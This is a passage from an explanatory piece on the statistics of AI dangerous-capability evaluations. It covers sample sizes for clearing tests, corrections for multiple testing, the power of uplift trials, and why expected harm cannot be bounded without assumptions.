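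Bukkapatnam and Karuturi define absence as a success rate below a safety threshold in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. They ask when $k$ successes in $n$ independent attempts justify concluding that the rate is below the threshold, which is the question a clearing test answers. They observe that evaluators readily produce evidence that a model can do something, but rarely produce rigorous evidence that it can't do it often enough to matter.

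### No successes in n attempts

The best result a developer can hope for is no successes at all. The equation for the 95 percent upper bound $U$ after 100 failures then extends to any number $n$ of independent attempts:

$$(1-U)^n=0.05,\qquad U=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

There is a simple approximation. Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-U)=\ln 0.05\approx-3.0$. When $U$ is small, $\ln(1-U)$ is close to $-U$, so

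$$U\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur credits it to James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand, who set it out for medical readers in 1983.

| Attempts, all failed | Exact upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 29 | 9.8% | 10.3% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Ten attempts are too few to show with 95 percent confidence that a model's success rate is below 10 percent, even if the model fails all of them. The minimum is 29 attempts. A model with a success rate of exactly 10 percent fails 28 times in a row 5.2 percent of the time and 29 times in a row 4.7 percent of the time.

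A model passes a 29-attempt test only if it has no successes. Allowing one success requires at least 46 attempts, and allowing two, three or four requires at least 61, 76 or 89. These figures assume that the evaluator fixes the plan in advance. If the evaluator plans 29 attempts but extends the test to 46 after seeing one success, a model at the threshold has a 7.2 percent chance of passing.

Some evaluations are too small to clear a model, whatever the results. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) examines whether solutions written by AI coding agents lose their passing verdicts when researchers rerun them under an offline policy. Showing that the loss rate is below the study's 3 percent threshold for concern takes at least 99 tasks with no losses. The pool for the programming language Go has only 91 tasks, so even if all of them were usable and none lost its verdict, the upper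 confidence limit on the loss rate would be 3.24 percent.

Attempts that give no usable result also make it harder to show that a capability is absent. In the study's main experiment, 281 of 312 solutions were usable, and none of those lost its verdict. When the researchers counted 11 of the unresolved cases as losses, the weighted loss rate rose to 3.9 percent. They concluded that their null result offers no assurance of safety.

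How an evaluator counts crashed attempts can decide whether a model passes. Suppose a model fails 95 of 100 attempts and the other 5 end in a software crash. If the evaluator discards the crashes, the upper bound on the model's success rate is 3.1 percent, and the model passes at a 10 percent threshold. If the evaluator counts them as successes, the bound rises to 10.2 percent and the model doesn't pass. The cautious choice is to count crashes as successes unless the evaluator can show that they were unrelated to how well the model was doing.

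### How often a safe model passes

Even when a plan allows a model to pass, a fairly safe model may usually fail. The next table gives the probability of passing for three clearing tests, each with a 10 percent threshold and a 5 percent limit on false clearances. Each column shows one test's power curve, except for the last row, which shows the false-clearance rate at the threshold.

| True success rate | 29 attempts, cut-off 0 | 100 attempts, cut-off 4 | 179 attempts, cut-off 11 |
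|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74.7% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 55.7% | 94.9% | over 99.9% |
| 3% | 41.3% | 81.8% | 99.2% |
| 5% | 22.6% | 43.6% | 81.3% |
| 8% | 8.9% | 9.0% | 22.3% |
| 10% | 4.7% | 2.4% | 4.9% |

The test with 29 attempts protects the public about as well as the one with 100, but it is much harder for developers to pass. A model needs a success rate below 0.8 percent, about one-thirteenth of the threshold, to have an 80 percent chance of failing all 29 attempts. That ratio is roughly the same for any test that allows no successes.

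An evaluator should calculate the cut-off before settling on a number of attempts, because a round number can waste effort. The clearing test has a cut-off of 4 successes at both 89 and 100 attempts, but its probability of passing a model with a 5 percent success rate falls from 54 percent to 44 percent, because the model has more chances to succeed and is allowed no more successes. At 103 attempts the cut-off rises to 5 and the probability of passing rises to 59 percent.

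### Attempts needed for 80 percent power

Researchers often plan for 80 percent power. For a threshold $p_0$ and a model whose true rate is $p_1$, the normal approximation to the binomial gives

$$n\approx\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2 .$$

The first number in the formula comes from the 5 percent limit on false clearances and the second from the 80 percent power. With $p_0=0.10$ and $p_1=0.05$, the formula gives 183 attempts. The exact calculation gives 179, with a cut-off of 11.

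The number of attempts needed depends most on the distance between the two rates, because the formula squares it. If the model's true rate is 2 percent, 61 attempts are enough. At 8 percent the evaluator needs about 1,300, and at 9 percent about 5,400. The same formula works for a flagging test. With 100 attempts, it flags a model whose true rate is 15 percent only about 43 percent of the time, and raising that chance to 80 percent takes about 250 attempts.

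An inability argument holds that a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do serious harm. AISI says that confidence in such an argument should decrease as evaluation results approach the threshold. One reason is that even a true claim of inability takes a larger sample to support near the threshold.

Someone may later give a released model better tools or software, and its success rate in the evaluation would then be out of date, however many attempts the evaluation included. *Safety Cases* (2024), a report on how developers can justify the safety of advanced AI, argues that inability arguments are conservative only if the developer shows a large margin of safety.

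Adding a margin reduces a test's power. If the evaluator halves the score threshold from 10 to 5 percent to allow for later improvements, a model with no successes needs 59 attempts to pass instead of 29. With 100 attempts, the maximum number of successes allowed drops from 4 to 1, and a model with a true success rate of 2 percent passes 40 percent of the time, down from 95 percent.

### Have published evaluations been large enough?

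Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive exact tests and power curves and apply them to published evaluations. They report that several widely cited findings of no dangerous capability were underpowered at the thresholds implied by their own policy claims. The abstract doesn't name the evaluations or give the thresholds, so it is better grounds for doubting negative findings in general than for judging any particular one.

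Kaur's calculations concern harm rates, meaning how often a model produces a harmful output when prompted, but the same arithmetic applies to success rates. The table shows how many consecutive prompts must produce no harmful output to meet each of three standards.

| Harm rate | False clearance below 5% | Odds of danger halved | Odds of danger cut tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 138 | 458 |
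| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 13,862 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 138,629 | 460,514 |

The required number grows tenfold from each row to the next, as the rule of three predicts. The last two columns compare a dangerous model at the stated rate with a safer one at half that rate. A clean result is less informative in that comparison because the two models are fairly similar. A model with a harm rate of 1 in 100 has a 5 percent chance of a clean result on 299 prompts, and a model with half that rate has a 22 percent chance, so a clean result lowers the odds of danger only by a factor of about 4.5.

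Kaur assumes that nobody can afford to run more than 100,000 independent trials. Under that limit, a clean result can't halve the odds of danger if the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. For such rare harms, Kaur recommends that developers stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. Cheaper testing would allow more trials and lower this cutoff.

The audit applies these calculations to eight public test suites, ranging from 250 prompts (XSTest) to 2,100 (a version of SafetyBench). Seven of the eight have enough prompts to keep false clearances below 5 percent when the harm rate is 1 in 100, but none does when it is 1 in 1,000. A model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would complete all 520 AdvBench prompts without a harmful output 59 percent of the time, and all 313 StrongREJECT prompts 73 percent of the time. A clean result on AdvBench gives an upper bound on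 the harm rate of 0.57 percent, or about 1 in 174, which a developer could report without further testing.

The suites do worse at comparing models. If one model has a harm rate of 1 percent and another has a rate of 0.5 percent, the chance of detecting the difference ranges from 15 percent with XSTest to 59 percent with SafetyBench. An 80 percent chance of detecting it requires about 3,700 prompts for each model. Because both rates are uncertain, a developer needs far more data to show that it has halved a 1 percent harm rate than to show only that the new rate is below 1 percent.

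These figures describe the suites' sizes, not how any model performed on them. Kaur takes the harm rates from published estimates, which are sparse, and applies the same rates to every suite. The suites also differ in what they measure. XSTest uses 250 harmless prompts to check whether a model refuses unnecessarily, while SafetyBench tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions. Kaur includes them because developers cite all eight suites in support of the same kind of claim. The calculations also assume independent prompts, but prompts written from shared templates provide less information than the same number of independent ones. In one of Kaur's examples, a correlation of 0.1 within groups of ten prompts cuts the effective number by a factor of 1.9. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then be equivalent to about 274 independent ones, fewer than the 299 needed at a harm rate of 1 in 100. The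 finding that these suites are far too small at 1 in 10,000 is therefore better supported than the finding that most of them are large enough at 1 in 100.

Kaur also finds that with 520 prompts and a harm rate of 1 percent, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful output. Both results are evidence of a lower harm rate. A model with a 1 percent harm rate would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, and one with half that rate would produce between two and three. A clean result therefore favours the safer model by a factor of about 14, and a single harmful output favours it by about 7. Kaur acknowledges that a harmful output can count towards safety in this way, but one confirmed success still refutes the claim that a model can't do something at all.

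Skilled testers can get the same evidence from far fewer trials. Suppose an expert's campaign would succeed against 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones. If the campaign fails, the odds of danger fall by a factor of 9. The same reduction takes about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. A campaign that would succeed against 90 percent of dangerous models and 85 percent of safe ones is nearly worthless, because its failure reduces the odds only by a factor of 1.5. The whole campaign counts as one trial, even if the expert sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply.

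To interpret a failed campaign, evaluators have to know how often a campaign succeeds against a dangerous model. Kaur recommends measuring this rate on a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability. According to Kaur, laboratories often build such models, but almost none report how often their testers succeed against them. Without that rate, readers can't tell whether a campaign failed because the model lacks the capability or because the testers failed to elicit it.

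### Clearing several capabilities

Developers usually test for many dangerous capabilities, and each test is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a model is exactly at the 10 percent threshold for ten capabilities, and the evaluator runs a clearing test with 100 attempts for each. Each test has a 2.4 percent chance of wrongly clearing the model. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one wrongly clears it is 21 percent.

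The Bonferroni correction limits this chance because the probability of at least one error in ten tests can't exceed the sum of their error probabilities, whether or not the tests are independent. If each test has at most a 0.5 percent chance of error, the chance of at least one error is at most 5 percent. *Multiple testing* (2026) states this as a theorem about the family-wise error rate, the probability of rejecting at least one true presumption.

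A developer needs the correction if it publishes a list of the capabilities it has cleared and wants at most a 5 percent chance that anything on the list is wrong. It doesn't need the correction if it will release the model only if the model passes all ten tests. A wrongful release would then require the model to be at or above at least one threshold and still pass the test for that capability, and the probability of this is at most 5 percent however many other tests there are. *Multiple testing* describes equivalence testing in the same way, as a case where the overall presumption is false only if every part of it is false.

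Applying the correction where it isn't needed makes a model with low true rates much more likely to fail. A model with a true rate of 2 percent on all ten capabilities passes each uncorrected test 95 percent of the time, so it passes all ten about 59 percent of the time. The correction lowers the cut-off from 4 to 2, which reduces the chance of passing all ten to 2 percent.

Even without the correction, the model passes all ten tests only 59 percent of the time, which would frustrate a developer. More testing can raise that to about 95 percent. This takes 129 attempts per capability instead of 100, with the cut-off raised to 7, and the limit on wrongful releases stays at 5 percent.

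Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also offer a less strict Simes correction. The evaluator ranks the ten p-values, compares the smallest with 0.5 percent, the next with 1 percent, and so on up to 5 percent, and rejects if any p-value is at or below its cutoff. In the correction's basic form, a rejection shows only that at least one of the ten capabilities is below its threshold, which is far too little to support a safety decision. The error guarantee also requires the tests to be independent or related in a suitable way.

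### Comparing people with and without a model

In an uplift trial, researchers compare how well people do with a model and without one. Some people achieve the harmful outcome unaided, so researchers must estimate two success rates instead of one to show that the model adds nothing.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which CSIS cites, reports the largest published laboratory trial. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks that together resemble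 the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to ask for. The researchers registered the trial in advance and judged the samples without knowing which group each came from.

The main outcome was whether a person completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

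That interval is consistent with anything from models cutting the success rate by three quarters to models multiplying it by 2.6. If 6.6 percent of novices can complete the work unaided, the upper end means that about 17 percent can with a model. The trial rules out a fivefold increase, which Vaccaro and colleagues gave as an example of a safety concern, but not a doubling.

Hong and colleagues designed the trial to be more sensitive than it was. They planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them, for which about 75 people per group would give 90 percent power. The tasks were much harder than experts and pilot tests had suggested. At the completion rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had about 36 percent power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73 percent power to detect a tripling.

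Results were more favourable to the models on less demanding outcomes. People with models did better on four of the five tasks, and 68.8 percent of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of those without models (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was larger (p = 0.025). That result is suggestive, but the researchers tested four tasks separately in this group, so a Bonferroni correction would require p < 0.0125. Restricting the comparison to people who stayed may also undo the balance that randomisation created between the two groups.

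After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model that combines all five tasks. They estimated that AI assistance raises success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95 percent credible interval (the range that contains the true value with 95 percent probability, under the model) from 0.74 to 2.62. The main outcome showed a slight decrease, but the combined estimate shows an increase because it draws on many more successes. Its accuracy depends on how similar the five tasks are.

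Measuring partial progress can help when the event of interest is rare. Kaur notes that defining the event more broadly raises its rate, so a fixed number of trials provides more information. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of them, a larger share of people with models reached the step than of people without. A trial that measures early steps can detect help that does not show up in nine completed workflows, provided that help with those steps matters for completing the workflow.

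The researchers conclude that mid-2025 models did not substantially increase novices' completion of complex laboratory work. That conclusion is fair if "substantially" means a fivefold increase, but too strong if it means a doubling. They also warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate. Participants found it hard to get accurate answers about assembling DNA, 40 percent of those with model access never uploaded an image, and newer models may help more.

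### How many people an uplift trial needs

Vaccaro and colleagues propose requiring 95 percent power at the smallest effect of safety concern. The table applies this standard with a one-sided 5 percent test and the normal approximation. The first three rows use the 6.6 percent in Hong and colleagues' internet group as the baseline.

| Smallest effect of concern | Success rates compared | People needed in each group |
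|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | 6.6% and 33% | about 50 |
| Threefold | 6.6% and 20% | about 140 |
| Doubling | 6.6% and 13% | about 440 |
| Fivefold, rare success | 0.1% and 0.5% | about 4,000 |

Hong and colleagues had enough participants to detect a fivefold effect, but only about a sixth of the number needed to detect a doubling. The last row is closer to the situation that worries biosecurity experts, in which almost nobody succeeds unaided. No laboratory could run an eight-week trial with 8,000 people, so to study rare outcomes, researchers have to test easier tasks or earlier steps and argue that the results carry over.

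When some people succeed with a model and nobody succeeds without one, the ratio of the two success rates is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the closest scrutiny. The flag makes sense if the true unaided rate is zero. But a trial with 1 success among 77 people with a model and 0 among 76 without also gives an infinite ratio, and if the model made no difference, a lone success would fall in the larger group about half the time. A flag based on observed counts would therefore appear in many trials of useless models.

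### When the group with the model does worse

Chance can also make a model look safer than the trial could possibly have shown. Suppose researchers run a trial with 100 people in each group, and 12 people succeed with the internet but only 6 with the model. The difference is −6 percentage points, with a standard error $\sigma$ of about 4.0 points. The one-sided 95 percent upper bound is

$$-6+1.645\times 4.0\approx 0.6 .$$

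Even if the model had no effect at all, a trial of this size would rule out an uplift of 1 percentage point only about 8 percent of the time. Taken literally, this trial's result does rule it out, but the bound is that low because of an unlucky group of participants. A larger trial would probably give a higher bound.

Particle physicists have the same problem when they search for a weak signal and see less than the expected background. Cowan, Cranmer and colleagues call it spurious exclusion in *Power-Constrained Limits* (2011). A test with a 5 percent error rate rejects a tiny effect about 5 percent of the time, even when the test has almost no power to distinguish it from no effect. Physicists run many searches, so they often see such exclusions.

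One remedy is the CLs method, which physicists developed during searches for the Higgs boson in the 1990s. For an uplift trial it works like this:

1. Choose an uplift $\mu$ and calculate $p_\mu$, the probability of a result at least as low as the observed one if the uplift is $\mu$.
2. Calculate the probability of a result that low if the model has no effect. In the physicists' notation this is $1-p_0$.
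3. Divide the first by the second:

$$\mathrm{CL}_s=\frac{p_\mu}{1-p_0}.$$

4. Exclude $\mu$ only if the ratio is below 5 percent.

In the trial above, a difference of −6 or lower has a probability of 4.1 percent if the uplift is 1 point, so the ordinary test excludes that uplift. But the probability is only 6.8 percent even if the model has no effect, so the ratio is 0.60 and CLs doesn't exclude an uplift of 1 point. For an uplift of 5 points, the probability is 0.31 percent, and the ratio of 0.046 is just low enough for CLs to exclude it. The CLs upper bound is 4.9 points.

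Cowan and colleagues proposed the power-constrained limit as a more transparent alternative. The researcher calculates how likely the trial would be to exclude each possible uplift if the model had no effect. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, this power is

$$M_0(\mu)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}-1.645\right).$$

An uplift is excluded only if the ordinary test rejects it and the test's power is above a chosen floor. Cowan and colleagues preferred a floor of 16 percent. With that floor, this trial cannot exclude any uplift below 2.6 points, so the reported bound is 2.6 points instead of 0.6.

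The table also shows the methods applied to Hong and colleagues' trial, where the group with models did 1.4 points worse, with a standard error of 3.8 points. The normal approximation is rough for so few completions.

| Method | Upper bound, invented trial | Upper bound, Hong and colleagues' trial |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary one-sided bound | 0.6 points | 4.9 points |
| Power-constrained, 16% floor | 2.6 points | 4.9 points |
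| CLs | 4.9 points | 6.6 points |
| Power-constrained, 50% floor | 6.6 points | 6.3 points |

The ordinary bound is eight times lower in the invented trial, although the two trials are about equally precise. With a floor of 50 percent, the bounds depend almost entirely on precision. Cowan and colleagues first thought 50 percent too extreme, because the constraint would then apply half the time when there is no effect. *Negatively Biased Relevant Subsets Induced by the Most-Powerful One-Sided Upper Confidence Limits* (Cousins, 2011) reports that they and the ATLAS experiment at CERN reconsidered within months, and that ATLAS used a 50 percent floor in a later Higgs analysis. A floor of 95 percent would apply Vaccaro and colleagues' standard for power after the trial as well as before it, and neither trial could then exclude an uplift smaller than about 12 points.

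Cousins doubts that a floor solves the underlying problem. He describes a betting game in which Peter announces ordinary 95 percent upper limits for a quantity that can't be negative, and Paula may bet against any of them at 19 to 1. She breaks even when 5 percent of the limits she bets against are wrong. If she bets only when Peter's measurement is negative, at least 10 percent of those limits are wrong, so she makes money using only information that Peter also has. The 95 percent guarantee holds over all experiments, but anyone who sees the results can pick out a group of experiments in which more than 5 percent of the limits are wrong.

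In an uplift trial, the equivalent of a negative measurement is a group that did worse with the model. The comparison isn't exact, because a model can make people worse at a task. Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and reagents. If the true effect can be negative, a bound near zero may be correct. The ordinary bound also keeps the rate of false clearances over repeated trials within its stated limit, whatever the true effect is.

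CLs and power-constrained limits wrongly clear fewer dangerous models than the ordinary bound does, but they also clear fewer safe ones. If the maximum acceptable uplift is 5 points, the ordinary bound would clear the models in both trials, while a 50 percent floor would clear neither. Cowan and colleagues recommend publishing both the constrained and unconstrained limits, so that readers can see whether the data ruled out an effect or the experiment was too insensitive to test for it.

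## What fails when no statistical model of the tasks is assumed?

Every bound so far depends on a formula for how often each result would occur for a given true value. For success-or-failure attempts, that formula is usually the binomial distribution. An evaluator may be unwilling to assume one, perhaps because the tasks vary in difficulty or because the scores are in hours or dollars. The test-interval correspondence still holds, since its proof doesn't depend on a particular formula, but using it requires a valid test for every value of a well-defined target quantity.

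Sometimes the target quantity is undefined. Kaur points out that a harm rate depends on the elicitation procedure, scoring rule, threat model and sampling protocol as well as the model being tested, so changing any of the first four changes the rate even if the model stays the same. "The model's hacking ability" becomes a target quantity only after the evaluator has fixed all four. In other cases the target is clear, but no useful test of it exists.

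### Random tasks and fixed lists

Success-or-failure scores require few assumptions. Suppose an evaluator draws 100 tasks at random from a very large population, and the model tries each task once. Even if some tasks are trivial for the model and others impossible, the draws are independent and each has the same chance of success, equal to the average success rate over the population. The number of successes therefore follows a binomial distribution, and the Clopper-Pearson bound is valid however much the tasks vary.

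Drawing tasks at random is the hard part because nobody has a complete list of harmful tasks, and evaluators usually write their own. Sometimes they can construct a population and sample from it. For example, they could list every serious vulnerability disclosed in the V8 browser component in one year and draw 20 at random. The interval would then apply to that year's list, but not to browsers in general.

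More often, the evaluator has a fixed list of tasks. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used five to test the capabilities of Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model. One was a constrained version of a public AI research competition, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. More attempts at such tasks give a better estimate of how well the model does on them, but no number of attempts gives a confidence interval for its performance on AI research as a whole. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and answering that from five tasks takes judgement.

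The clearing test still works when some tasks are harder than others, if the target is the average success rate on the list. Suppose a model tries five tasks 20 times each, solves one of them half the time and never solves the other four, so its average success rate is 10 percent. The chance of 4 or fewer successes in 100 attempts is 0.6 percent, compared with 2.4 percent if every task had a 10 percent success rate. Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1956 that differences between tasks can't raise the chance of a count this far below the expected one, as long as the attempts are independent.

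The test is unreliable when the evaluator treats a few tasks as a sample from a population and counts every attempt as a separate draw. The table shows how often a model with an average success rate of 10 percent over the population would wrongly pass the clearing test, which has a cut-off of 4 successes in 100 attempts. In one population the model always solves a tenth of the tasks, and in the other it solves a fifth of them half the time. In both, it never solves the remaining tasks.

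| Plan, with tasks drawn at random | Always solves 10% of tasks | Solves 20% of tasks half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, 1 attempt each | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 10 tasks, 10 attempts each | 34.9% | 21.0% |
| 5 tasks, 20 attempts each | 59.0% | 33.0% |
| 1 task, 100 attempts | 90.0% | 80.0% |

An evaluator who draws ten tasks has a 35 percent chance of getting none that the first model can solve. In that case, all 100 attempts fail, and the usual calculation gives an upper bound of 3 percent on the model's success rate.

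### How repeated attempts shrink the sample

Attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome, so each new one adds less information than an attempt at a new task. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two attempts at the same task, and suppose every task gets $m$ attempts. Each attempt is correlated with $m-1$ others, which multiplies the variance of the observed success rate by the design effect:

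$$D=1+(m-1)\rho,\qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{D}.$$

Here $n$ is the total number of attempts and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective sample size, the number of independent attempts that would give the same variance. For the model that solves a fifth of tasks half the time, $\rho$ is 0.44. With ten attempts at each of ten tasks, the design effect is 5, so the 100 attempts are equivalent to 20 independent ones, which are too few to clear any model at a 10 percent threshold.

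The correlation can be much higher on real tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed tasks had a success rate of 50 percent, the correlation would be about 0.67. METR runs each task six times, and at that correlation six runs give as much information as about 1.4 attempts at separate tasks. Even unlimited runs would give only as much as 1.5. The true correlation is probably somewhat lower, because a model with a 90 percent success rate on a task still succeeds in all six runs about half the time.

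To use the formula, an evaluator has to know $\rho$, which a weak model's results may not reveal. If all 100 attempts fail, the results don't show whether successes would have clustered on a few tasks. The cautious choice is to assume a correlation of 1 and count each task once. With no successes on ten tasks, the upper bound is then 25.9 percent.

### Expected harm and the Bahadur-Savage theorem

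Hours, costs and dollars of damage have no upper limit, unlike a success rate, which can't exceed 100 percent. This matters for putting an upper bound on expected harm, because Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, showed that useful confidence limits for an average don't exist under very weak assumptions.

Their theorem applies to a collection of probability distributions with three properties:

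1. Every distribution in the collection has a finite mean.
2. Every real number is the mean of some distribution in the collection.
3. Mixing two distributions in the collection gives another one in the collection.

Suppose a confidence set $C$ contains the true mean with probability at least $1-\alpha$ under every distribution $F$ in the collection. Then

$$P_F(m\in C)\ge 1-\alpha\quad\text{for every number } m \text{ and every } F.$$

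A 95 percent confidence set for the mean must contain every false value with at least 95 percent probability, the same requirement as for the true value. By the correspondence theorem, a valid test of the mean at the 5 percent level therefore has at most 5 percent power against any alternative. The evaluator would have at least as much power by ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5 percent of the time.

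Damage can't be negative, so the second property doesn't hold as stated. Chen (2023) works through the theorem in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, aiming to show that no nontrivial upper bound exists for the mean of a non-negative quantity. The proof idea still works with a rare extreme value.

Suppose that an AI-assisted attack causes $1 million of damage on average, under a distribution $F$. A second distribution $G$ is the same except that one attack in 10,000 causes $100 billion. Expected damage under $G$ is about $11 million. But if an evaluator simulates 100 attacks, the chance that none is a catastrophe is

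$$(1-0.0001)^{100}\approx 0.99,$$

and the results then look exactly like results from $F$. A valid 95 percent upper bound has to be at least $11 million in 95 percent of evaluations under $G$. Because the two distributions nearly always produce the same data, the bound also has to be at least $11 million in almost 95 percent of evaluations under $F$, where the true figure is $1 million.

If the catastrophe is rarer but more damaging, the expected damage can grow without limit while the chance of seeing the catastrophe in 100 attempts falls towards zero. An upper bound that is valid for all these distributions has to be infinite in at least 95 percent of evaluations. Running a million attempts doesn't help, because the same argument works with a catastrophe that happens once in a trillion attacks. Chen's statement of the theorem also covers plans in which the evaluator decides after each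 attempt whether to continue.

An evaluator who ignores the theorem can still compute the average damage plus or minus two standard errors. Under $G$, that interval will usually lie near $1 million and exclude the true value of $11 million, and the evaluator could not detect the mistake from the data.

The problem affects clearing tests more than flagging tests. An evaluator can cap every loss at $10 million, which can only lower the mean, and then calculate a lower bound for the mean of the capped losses. That is also a valid lower bound for expected damage. Testing can therefore show that expected damage is above a threshold, but showing that it is below one requires further assumptions.

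An evaluator can also bound how often large losses happen. The largest loss in 100 independent attacks is a valid 95 percent upper bound for the 97th percentile, because the chance that all 100 losses fall below that percentile is $0.97^{100}$, or 4.8 percent. So, with 95 percent confidence, at most 3 percent of attacks do more damage than the worst one observed. To assess expected harm, though, a decision-maker also needs to know how bad those 3 percent could be.

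### When scores have a known maximum

In practice, no attack can cause infinite damage, and a known maximum is enough to restore finite bounds. If independent scores all lie between 0 and $B$, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95 percent upper bound for the mean:

$$U=\bar{x}+B\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}} .$$

With 100 attempts, the bound is the observed average $\bar{x}$ plus 12.2 percent of the maximum. With 1,000 attempts, the margin falls to 3.9 percent. The formula requires no information about the shape of the distribution, but it gives the same margin whether the scores vary a lot or not at all. If a model scores zero every time, it takes 150 attempts to bring the bound below a threshold of 10 percent of the maximum, compared with 29 for the exact binomial test on success-or-failure scores.

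Newer methods get narrower bounds from an imaginary betting game. Scale the scores to lie between 0 and 1, and imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the true mean is below some value $m$. An attempt with score $X$ multiplies the gambler's money by

$$1+\lambda(m-X),$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the bet, chosen in advance between 0 and 1. If the true mean is $m$ or higher, the gambler can't expect to make money. By Markov's inequality, the chance of finishing with $20 or more is then at most 1 in 20. The evaluator rejects $m$ if the gambler has at least $20 at the end. Inverting this test for every $m$, as in Neyman's construction, gives the bound.

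The next table compares the methods for 100 attempts, with $\lambda=0.8$ for the betting bound.

| Scores, as a share of the maximum | Hoeffding | Betting | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% on every attempt | 12.2% | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| 4% on every attempt | 16.2% | 7.8% | does not apply |
| 100% on 4 attempts, 0% on 96 | 16.2% | 10.9% | 8.9% |

The betting bound is lower when the scores are consistent, because the gambler never loses much at once. It can also handle repeated attempts at randomly drawn tasks if the evaluator uses the share of successes on each task as one score. Correlation between attempts at the same task then no longer matters.

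An evaluator can cap hours and computing costs by stopping every attempt at a fixed limit. The quantity being estimated is then the average under that limit. Damage outside the test can't be capped this way, so its maximum has to be based on something else, such as the value of the systems an attacker could reach. The bound depends heavily on this maximum. If the maximum is $100 billion and 100 simulated attacks do no damage, the betting bound on expected damage is still $3.8 billion. Lowering the bound to $10 million would take about 30,000 harmless attempts, even under the most favourable method.

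### Permutation tests and the size of uplift

Researchers who compare people with and without access to an AI model can avoid assumptions about the distribution of outcomes by assigning participants to groups at random. A permutation test then tests the hypothesis that every participant would have had the same result in either group. Under that hypothesis, the researchers can calculate what the result would have been for every other possible assignment.

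Suppose eight people carry out a procedure. The four with a model take 20, 22, 25 and 31 hours, and the four with only the internet take 30, 34, 38 and 41. There are 70 ways to divide eight people into two groups of four. The first group's total is at or below the observed 98 hours in only two of them, so the p-value is 2/70, or 2.9 percent. The researchers can reject the hypothesis that the model made no difference without assuming that the times follow a normal distribution or that the participants represent a larger population.

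To get an interval for the time saved, the researchers would need a valid test of every possible saving. Testing a saving of 10 hours requires knowing how long each person would have taken in the other group, and nobody observed that. If the researchers assume that the model saves everyone the same number of hours, they can fill in the missing times. They add the supposed saving to the model group's times and run the permutation test again. Repeating this for every possible saving gives a 90 percent interval from 4 to 18.5 hours.

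That interval depends on the assumption that the effect is the same for everyone. Suppose one participant would have taken 1,000 hours unaided but needs only 25 with the model. Half the time, random assignment puts this person in the model group, and the trial records the 25 hours but not the 975 saved. This one person raises the average saving to more than 120 hours even if the model helps nobody else. The test of "no difference to anyone" remains valid, but the interval may be far too low.

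Success-or-failure outcomes are easier because each unseen outcome has only two possible values. A constant effect makes little sense here, since a model can't make one person succeed 10 percentage points more. But researchers can test every possible combination of people whom the model helps, hinders or leaves unaffected. The combinations that the test doesn't reject give a valid interval for the average effect. This method would work for the main outcome of the novice biology trial, which was whether each person completed the core tasks. The interval would cover only the people in the trial. Applying it to potential attackers would require treating the participants as a random sample of them, just as generalizing from a fixed list of tasks requires treating those tasks as a random sample.

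### Normal approximations in small evaluations

Evaluators often take a shortcut and assume that the average score is roughly normally distributed, which the central limit theorem guarantees for large enough samples. For $N$ success-or-failure attempts with observed success rate $\hat p$, the usual 95 percent interval is

$$\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N}} .$$

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested how well this works when $N$ is small. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 100 percent. For each rate, they simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 evaluations. They repeated this experiment five times and measured the coverage of each type of interval.

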